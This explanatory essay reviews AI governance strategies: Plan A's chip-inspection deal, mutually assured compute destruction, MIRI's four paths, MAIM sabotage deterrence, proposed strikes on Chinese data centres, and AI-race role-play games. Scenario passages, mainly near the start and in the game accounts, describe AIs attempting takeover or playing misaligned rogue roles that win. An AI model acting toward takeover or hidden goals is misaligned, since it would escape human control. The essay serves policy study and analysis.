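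The three AIs plan to enforce the bargain with Consensus-1, the treaty-keeping AI from *AI 2027*, but the special chips it needs will take almost a year to make. For the first few months, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips. They then replace these measures with devices that let auditors check what the servers are doing, and the data centres gradually come back online. The White House knows about the division of space, while the other governments know only about a public arms control treaty. In later decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes.

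Veld chose the peaceful ending, in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to work out. He thinks the deal could also have collapsed, in which case the AIs would have tried to take over and a world war would have followed. If other authors choose endings the same way, published scenarios will contain fewer wars than their authors expect. Kokotajlo found the ending a little too fast and too optimistic. He thought America might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. Veld also says he is more optimistic than the rest of the team about aligning AI, and without Elara-3 nobody in the story would be bargaining for humanity.

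### How Plan A reaches a deal

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes what its authors think governments should do. They decided that American leaders would make wise choices, but intended other countries to behave as they would in real life. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

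In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. A series of incidents alarms the next president, but analysts say China will overtake America if America slows down alone. So the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China accepts because it shares some of these fears and prefers a draw to the defeat it expects.

Kokotajlo concedes that real Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, and would want a deal only if they took seriously the risk of losing control of AI or decided that they could not catch up. He guesses that America is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But a deal that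 kept America well ahead, he argues, would look to Beijing like containment.

The two governments do not trust each other, so the plan relies on inspection. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and most existing chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten. These chips go to licensed sites where each side can monitor the other's activity. A secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan aims to finish by 2040.

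The deal bans rapid intelligence explosions. Companies can keep training new models, but only below a ceiling that both countries raise together, and they must publish their research methods but not their model weights. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at roughly the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, under guard, until people are confident enough to allow superintelligence.

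But a breakdown of the deal becomes more dangerous every year because the number of chips keeps growing. Tom Davidson calculates the effect in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the paper estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

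### Data centres as hostages

The proposed solution is to make sure that the new chips do not outlast the deal. Each country builds its new data centres within easy reach of its rival, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. A passage that hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary* describes what should happen if the deal fails. American and Canadian forces move in on the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. Kokotajlo also suggests a less violent method, in which each country's chips stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the other country.

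The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to keep the fighting away from home territory. Kokotajlo says that if China had to fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia to stop an intelligence explosion, the attack could easily lead to a third world war. He hopes that seizing a remote site in Mongolia would be less likely to start one, but he does not rule it out.

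Friedman objects that exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side has weapons, such as missiles on submarines, that would survive a surprise attack, so neither has to strike first. The data centres in Plan A are valuable and deliberately easy to destroy. Friedman thinks this would encourage pre-emptive attacks, sabotage and seizure, and that a false alarm could lead one side to destroy them in a hurry.

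Kokotajlo partly answers this in his defence of the plan in the 80,000 Hours interview. He argues that a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, with enormous damage to its economy, so it would attack only to stop something it feared even more, and not over a tariff.

A first strike would also gain less than Friedman's comparison suggests. A nuclear first strike is meant to destroy the weapons the enemy would retaliate with, but bombing Chinese data centres in Canada would leave China's army and its codes for American chips intact. The greater danger is that a government expecting to lose its data centres might first use them to start its own intelligence explosion.

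The risk of a false alarm remains. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery in 2031, and the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for something more formal.

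Davidson has the opposite worry, that neither side would carry out the threat. Suppose China finds that America has secretly begun an intelligence explosion. If China destroys the American data centres, it will lose its own, along with much of its economy, and America may already have copied its new model elsewhere. Both countries also keep some older chips in storage, beyond the other's reach. Davidson estimates that in 2040 America would have about twice as much compute as China before the destruction and ten times as much after it, so China would fall further behind.

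Kokotajlo accepts that a government might back down in this situation. He argues that if it was not frightened enough to act, the danger would probably be smaller, and that the world would at least have gained several years to prepare. He also calls Davidson's alternative very reasonable. It would limit new chips and let software improve slowly.

Friedman fears that governments would destroy the data centres too readily, while Davidson fears they would hesitate too long. Both could be right, about different crises. In a war over Taiwan, each side might destroy the other's data centres within hours. If one side was only suspected of cheating, its rival could spend a week arguing about the evidence, which would be too long by the late 2030s.

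### MIRI's four paths

Barnett and Scher do not tell a story. They describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an "off switch" and later agree to halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
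| Companies continue under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They favour a halt because they believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that building one soon would likely cause human extinction. If they are right, it makes little difference which country wins the race. The off switch is the set of laws, institutions and chip controls that would let countries stop dangerous AI work whenever they chose. A halt would then last until researchers could justify continuing, which might take decades.

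The American project is close to what Aschenbrenner proposed. Barnett and Scher write that, to succeed, it would have to stay ahead, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits on hardware or software, keep control of its AI, turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. They consider light regulation extremely unsafe and do not expect it to last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies.

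The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the low risk of war under a halt seems to assume that the important countries have joined and are complying. If one of them refused, the others would have to let it continue or stop it, perhaps by force. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to bring about and is not a complete strategy.

Plan A argues that a full shutdown would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. Alexander cites the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who rely on AIs for alignment research to reach wrong answers and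 then press on, but he thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a shutdown if it proved more feasible and more stable than Plan A. The two camps disagree less about the danger than about how long an agreement can last and how far to trust AI researchers that are not yet fully aligned.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control lower on this path than under an American project or light regulation, because threats of sabotage could slow AI development without a treaty. The path resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Such deterrence works only while each country can see what its rivals are building and can damage it. Security at the leading projects must also stop terrorists without shutting out foreign governments.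 Both conditions probably held in 2025, when training the best models took many thousands of chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

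## The argument that rivals will sabotage each other's AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

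The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, whose members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". David Abecassis recalls this in *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 MIRI essay. Yudkowsky wanted governments to make an agreement first and use force to uphold it, whereas under MAIM the threats come first and an agreement may or may not follow.

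### How the argument works

The argument starts from rivals' fear of what a country could do if it alone had superintelligence. Its AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and it might even find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would do little to reassure Russia. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. The builders might also lose control of the system, which would endanger their allies as much as their enemies.

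Rival governments then have to detect the danger in advance. They can watch chips, data centres and the work of leading scientists, and security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign spies to learn a good deal. The clearest warning would be what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research without humans. Hendrycks has said this would involve thousands of AIs and probably take months, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere.

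The rival must also be able to stop the project. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills buildings that are too big and too hot to put underground easily. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If all this is true, a government considering a race for superintelligence should expect to lose the project before finishing it, and so should not start.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe measures. It begins with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down. It also lets an attacker who does not know what will work find out whether a mild measure is enough.

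The system could easily go wrong, so the paper proposes ways to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, and keep talking as AI changed. They would learn to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They would not fortify large data centres, and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Later they would let rivals verify where their chips were and inspect data centres with the help of AI. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada take the same idea considerably further.

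### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the claim that states will sabotage threatening AI projects with the claim that they should accept this and build a system around it. A commenter who defended the paper under their post agreed that it could have been clearer. As a prediction, the commenter wrote, MAIM means governments can already cripple projects that need huge concentrations of chips, and have reason to do so if a rival is pulling far ahead. As a recommendation, it means governments should keep these projects vulnerable even when technology no longer makes them so. They might, for example, agree to concentrate their compute in a few places or leave it unfortified.

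Much of the defence of MAIM depends on the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other's AI projects. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned about attacks based on poor intelligence, and other critics warned about sudden breakthroughs. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both are dangerous but reply that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. This is a good answer if governments are going to attack each other's projects anyway, but if they would otherwise have tolerated the projects, announcing threats and leaving data centres exposed would create a new danger.

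There is little evidence for the prediction so far. Abecassis asks why governments trying to hold back a rival's AI had not already gone beyond export controls. The stakes may not yet have looked high enough, but we would see the same restraint if the prediction were wrong. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026, but Iran was responding to a military operation, not trying to stop a superintelligence project.

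Wildeford and Delaney point out that the recommendation would also lock in the present balance of power, and the United States would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They describe an alternative in which Washington promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifies its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

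### How likely sabotage has to be

Whether a threat deters depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that a government values winning the race at G, and that it would lose L if sabotage stopped its project. Call the probability that sabotage stops it s, and count holding back as zero. Racing then brings a gain of G with probability 1 − s and a loss of L with probability s. A government that cares only about its average result will hold back if

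(1 − s)G < sL, which is the same as s > G / (G + L).

With G at 100 and L at 20, s has to exceed 83% to deter racing. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of detecting the project in time and, if it does, a 90% chance of disabling it. Those would be excellent odds for any intelligence service, but together they give only an 81% chance of stopping the project, and racing is still worth 2.8 on average. If L rises to 30, the threshold falls to 77% and an 81% chance is enough.

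The numbers are invented, but changing them shows which beliefs matter:

| What the racing government believes | G | L | s must exceed | Is 81% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage would do moderate harm | 100 | 20 | 83% | No |
| Sabotage would do more harm | 100 | 30 | 77% | Yes |
| Sabotage would cost little more than giving up | 100 | 5 | 95% | No |
| Sabotage would do more harm, but winning would also remove a grave threat from the rival | 150 | 30 | 83% | No |
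| Sabotage would do moderate harm, but winning is worth less because the AI might escape control | 70 | 20 | 78% | Yes |

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published the same month as the paper, objects that L is low. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage.

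Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racer would also have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow its research. If it continued anyway, its rivals would take steadily harsher measures, each of which would raise L in the formula.

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a government that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make it suffer even if the project succeeds. Experts on deterrence often consider denial more stable. But Abecassis doubts that sabotage can make failure certain enough for denial to work, and concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This version of MAIM is the most likely to deter, but also the most likely to lead to war if deterrence fails.

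Fear of the rival gives China a reason to sabotage an American project, but it also gives America a reason to continue, because stopping might let China win. Fear of losing control of the AI is more helpful, since it makes winning less attractive without making anyone's attack more destructive.

Abecassis notes that states often dislike risk, so a state facing an 81% chance of losing an enormous investment might hold back even though racing had the better average result. It might also underestimate s, because its rival has good reason to hide what its spies and hackers can do.

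### Would superintelligence threaten a rival's survival?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead in AI would necessarily lead to world domination. AI advanced fairly steadily from 2022 to 2025, with China only about six months behind the United States, and China could probably steal a model it could not build. A country with well-protected nuclear weapons would also keep its ability to retaliate.

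Delaney develops the nuclear point in a separate essay, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Nuclear command systems can be cut off completely from outside networks. An early superintelligence might try other methods, such as sending tiny drones to jam missile launchers with small explosions, but it would probably miss some launchers. The country under attack could still have dozens of warheads and would probably use them.

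Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also casts doubt on how much AGI would help on the battlefield, where it would meet many of the difficulties that make decisive victories between great powers rare. Policymakers who share this view should have little reason to start a preventive war over AGI.

Defenders of MAIM reply that a recursion could suddenly make a small lead permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's post adds that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This is true, but theft also leaves two dangerous projects instead of one.

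China would also have to believe that it was in danger. Delaney gave this about a 70% chance. He expected Chinese awareness of AI to grow greatly, but thought the Chinese establishment might still find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident, because spies and cyber forces need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's technology and Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to AI as American ones. China will therefore probably have plans for sabotage. But governments make many plans they never use, and it is unclear whether China's leaders would risk a war by carrying these out.

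### Could a rival see it coming?

Jason Ross Arnold thinks this is MAIM's weakest point. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or American spies might miss a powerful new way of designing models, and China would reach superintelligence first.

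Chips and data centres are easiest to count, but counting them does not reveal new algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that had cost considerably less than its American competitors. Arnold points out that at least a dozen American organisations were developing advanced models, some at several sites. Chinese companies would be harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the government. A spy who can see how far a rival has got can often also steal the work, so the rival may not believe that the spying is only for reassurance.

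This uncertainty could push both sides to attack early, even if neither is close to superintelligence. If each government thinks the other will strike as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike before the other becomes suspicious.

No test can show what an AI system might do as reliably as nuclear inspectors can identify a missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Russian missiles that looked identical from the outside, though the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

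Governments would also have to agree on a red line, a point at which sabotage would follow. Abecassis fears that a country could approach it in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, even if nobody built it for that. Its makers cannot reliably predict how good it will be, and they can keep improving it after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on a country crossing the line, and nobody can tell whether it has without inspections.

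Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research by a huge fleet of AIs is a usable red line, and that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, people obey laws even though they often contain undefined words like "reasonable".

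The comparison with the power grid is not very reassuring, because a recursion might begin as a slightly more automated version of last month's work, whereas a national blackout is obvious to everyone as soon as it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if communication fails, an early act of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. It can, but the rival may instead conclude that it is under attack.

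### Would sabotage stop the work?

A company can rebuild a ruined data centre or move its training elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney add that it might spread the work over many sites or put it underground, and that better algorithms do not depend on any particular building. Abecassis thinks most attacks would only cause a delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a saved copy.

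Even Stuxnet, the most famous act of cyber-sabotage, was only partly successful. The computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but it probably affected about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips come in different types and belong to different organisations, and their owners could stop an attack from spreading by turning off the power.

Abecassis has also watched people try sabotage in tabletop exercises about the AI race. The American and Chinese teams often attacked each other's projects covertly, which slowed progress on both sides. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is limited, and the games' designers had to decide how much damage each attack would do. *AI 2027* similarly assumes that American cyberattacks slow DeepCent but never stop it.

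Rebuilding makes deterrence harder. Suppose that a rival has an 81% chance of stopping a project each time, and that the country can start again twice. The rival then has to succeed three times in a row, and the chance of that is only 53%. (This assumes that each attempt is independent. In practice both sides would learn from the last one.)

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM only has to hold back dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. Protecting a project against every kind of attack would also take time that its developers would rather spend on research. A delay could be worth having. If China were six months behind and set the Americans back by six months, it would draw level. That gives China a reason to attack, but it does little to deter the Americans from starting the project.

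### Would the attacker dare?

China would have to consider how America might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington expected them to, it could dismiss their threats as a bluff.

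Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Both sides understood this during the Cold War. None of these conditions clearly holds for AI. An advanced AI might also act on its own, whereas nuclear weapons do nothing until somebody launches them.

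Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics take the comparison with MAD too literally. Under MAD, a country retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it disrupts a rival's project before the project can threaten it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who did it, so MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker or being able to strike back.

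This answers only part of the objection. A country can sabotage a rival's project without having a secure second strike, but it must still fear retaliation if the rival has one. Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack on its nuclear programme, whereas the United States and China both have them. The commenter who defended MAIM concedes that a country could protect its AI project by threatening all-out retaliation, and calls this plausible but destabilising.

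The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses aggression with self-defence, because the aggressor is the country trying to dominate everyone else. At present most people would disagree, since training an AI model is normal and bombing a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became accepted over many years, and if AI advances as fast as they fear, governments may have to act before attitudes change.

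### Other ways to keep the peace

Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of huge amounts of compute in one place. Foreign governments could see both more easily than they could judge a model's abilities, and would have longer to respond. But the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Two of the RAND commentators have since worked on alternatives that depend less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries restrain themselves, reassure each other and become more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. The United States would strengthen its AI industry against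 disruption and prepare to counter new weapons that an enemy developed with AI.

In the deterrence formula, resilience lowers G. If America could withstand whatever China built, China would gain less by building it first, and America would have less reason to bomb China's AI projects. Lowering G seems safer than raising L, if resilience is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that nobody can prepare for weapons that only a superintelligence could invent.

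### Strikes on Chinese data centres

Critics of MAIM mostly imagine China attacking a leading American project. Jacob Stokes considers the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines the choices Washington and Beijing would face as one or both approached it.

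Stokes notes that America leads by only months and that China could make a sudden breakthrough, perhaps in robotics. According to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, his options for stopping China range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. They include preventive strikes before China has AGI. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, quotes Stokes calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

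The strikes made headlines, including Futurism's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). CNAS's own summary makes a milder recommendation, calling for a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. At an online event in September, Stokes added that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such an intervention. An exercise could help by making officials say how sure they would want to be before recommending an attack, and what they would do if they never became that sure.

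Other parts of the report weaken the case for striking. CNAS says that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, which might not be possible. It also finds that AGI is not the main goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, although it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. A preventive strike could therefore start a war over an advantage that China would never have gained. The report also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, which would be far less dangerous than a strike. Stokes admits, however, that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technical secrets.

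According to 华侨网, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that any attack on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He said it would be extremely reckless to attack them over how China might or might not use them in future. Better intelligence would only partly answer this objection. Spies might learn what a data centre was doing, but a preventive strike would also depend on a guess about what China's leaders would do with AGI, which they might not have decided yet.

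## Role-play games about AI governance

David Abecassis of MIRI based some of his doubts about sabotage on tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese teams attacked each other's AI projects. In such games the players decide whether to race, negotiate or fight, within limits the designers set. Intelligence Rising, the game from the Paris session, and the AI Futures Project's exercise based on the story of *AI 2027* both have long track records.

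### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and two Oxford researchers tried out the first version of a role-play game about AI futures in July 2017. For two years the game had almost no rules. Players chose roles and attempted whatever they liked, and a facilitator decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a session in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment stood at 17.1%, but most people were content because they received a basic income, and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had also developed AGI, and insiders' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

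The stories varied so much that it was hard to find patterns. In 2019 the designers wrote a more structured game. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page now lists five versions, including an educational board game. The structured game usually has four teams, which play the United States, China and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the 2019 design, a president and a defence chief ran each country, and a chief executive and the head of the AI lab ran each company. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

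Each team has a budget, scores for hard, soft and cyber power, and AI researchers, whom it assigns to a technology tree in which each discovery unlocks later ones. The tree has two branches, one for better language models and one for AIs that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. These branches lead to two kinds of transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals, and the other is a collection of specialised AI services that could change society just as much.

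*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, gives two ways to win. A team wins if its budget or one of its powers is three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it develops transformative AI safely. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or anyone develops transformative AI without enough safety work.

Teams choose their moves without knowing what the others will do that turn, and they can keep some moves secret. In the debrief after the game, the facilitator reveals what was hidden. The players then discuss how well they did and any rulings they disagreed with.

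Players can attempt almost anything and the rules cannot cover it all, so there is usually plenty to object to. If the American team tries to nationalise Alphabet, the facilitator has to decide whether it succeeds. The facilitator also decides how safe an advanced AI is, and so whether everyone loses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that different facilitators settled both questions differently.

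### One turn

A game has four to six rounds of about half an hour. In each round a team takes two actions, at least one of them in public, and must assign all its AI talent.

Suppose the players running Alphabet have three units of talent. They negotiate with the other teams and then withdraw to agree on a plan. Alphabet publicly promises to share its safety tests with the American government, and secretly uses its cyber power to try to steal Tencent's research. It assigns all three units of talent to a general language model, an early step on the language branch.

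The facilitator resolves every team's moves together by rolling six-sided dice, where a 5 or a 6 is a success. Under the 2019 rules, each unit of talent on a project earns one die. With three dice, Alphabet has about a 70% chance of getting its language model if one success is enough, because the chance that all three fail is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

The model gives Alphabet a fourth unit of talent, which raises its chance of success on the next project to 80%. A fifth unit would raise it to 87%. This is a small version of the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. The model also lets Alphabet develop a text-completion product, which adds a point to its budget, or automated propaganda, which adds a point to its soft power.

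The facilitator then tells Alphabet privately whether the theft worked, announces the public results and describes how the world has changed. If another team has used propaganda of its own, for example, the facilitator might announce unrest and lower global stability. The teams have to respond to this in the next round.

### What happened in 43 games

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. These groups included seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses and four AI companies. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

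The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as military threats and espionage, by prominence, but they did so for only 17 games. For the study, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the sessions, gave the three facilitators their own forms to refresh their memories. Each answered three broad questions alone, and then they sorted the answers together using virtual sticky notes.

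The findings are therefore three people's impressions, expressed in words like "generally" and "sometimes" rather than percentages. Axios quotes the main ones. The companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The designers became more worried about this over the years.

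Players also repeatedly made international agreements but had trouble making them last. It is unclear from the study whether this happened in ten games or thirty. Avin and colleagues had found earlier that agreements came more easily when teams began cooperating early or saw a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion. Players who saw such a threat sometimes even forgave espionage and sabotage. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was also very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

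The study's facilitators admit that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, and they exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so their impressions are not independent. The study counts at least 22 of its 38 games as paid workshops and 17 as unpaid, so one of these figures must be slightly off. Clients who pay for a workshop on AI risk probably want it to be memorable, and facilitators can easily make it so because they decide how safe the AI is.

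Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong that gives some reason to take the players' choices seriously. The researchers asked people to forecast decisions in real conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position, while groups that acted out the conflict predicted the decisions much more accurately. But the researchers could compare the role-play with what had really happened, which nobody can yet do for a race to superintelligence.

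### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Intelligence Rising begins years before transformative AI, whereas the AI Futures Project's exercise starts in the middle of the crisis. It is set in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen the weights. According to the project's *About Us* page, this is the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After it, governments would consider extreme moves.

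The exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staff and journalists. One player's account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a session in which the writer played a rogue AI, others played an American president and a chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community.

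In some versions, the person playing the AI draws its goals at random. The goals may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture, so the other players cannot assume that the AI is a friend or an enemy. This is good design because it stops a facilitator from making the AI hostile just to get a dramatic ending. But the designers still have to choose the odds. If two-thirds of the possible goals are misaligned, humans will probably lose more games than if one-third are, even if they play equally well.

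The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times, and most games have ended with superintelligence. Every game has included cyberattacks. In some games China has invaded Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The games start from such a tense situation that these outcomes are weak evidence of how likely a real war is.

### Two attempts at a pause

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two versions of the exercise in which one government was unusually worried about AI and unusually capable. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and capable one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players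 behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. America has more compute and international influence, so without an agreement it would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China should therefore accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future. In the Plan A game, China could not even persuade economic partners like Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes the pause, it has no comparable offer to make. It can put all its effort into safety and catching up on compute, but American leaders who are ahead and do not fear an AI takeover have little reason to stop.

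The explanation is plausible, but the two games are anecdotes. The players may have differed in skill, and a fresh draw of the AI's goals could have made one game much harder than the other. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have pushed harder for a deal early, and wanted to try the game again. The team also had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence. The American pause succeeded in large part because that game assumed a US government that already wanted what Plan A's critics doubt it would ever accept.

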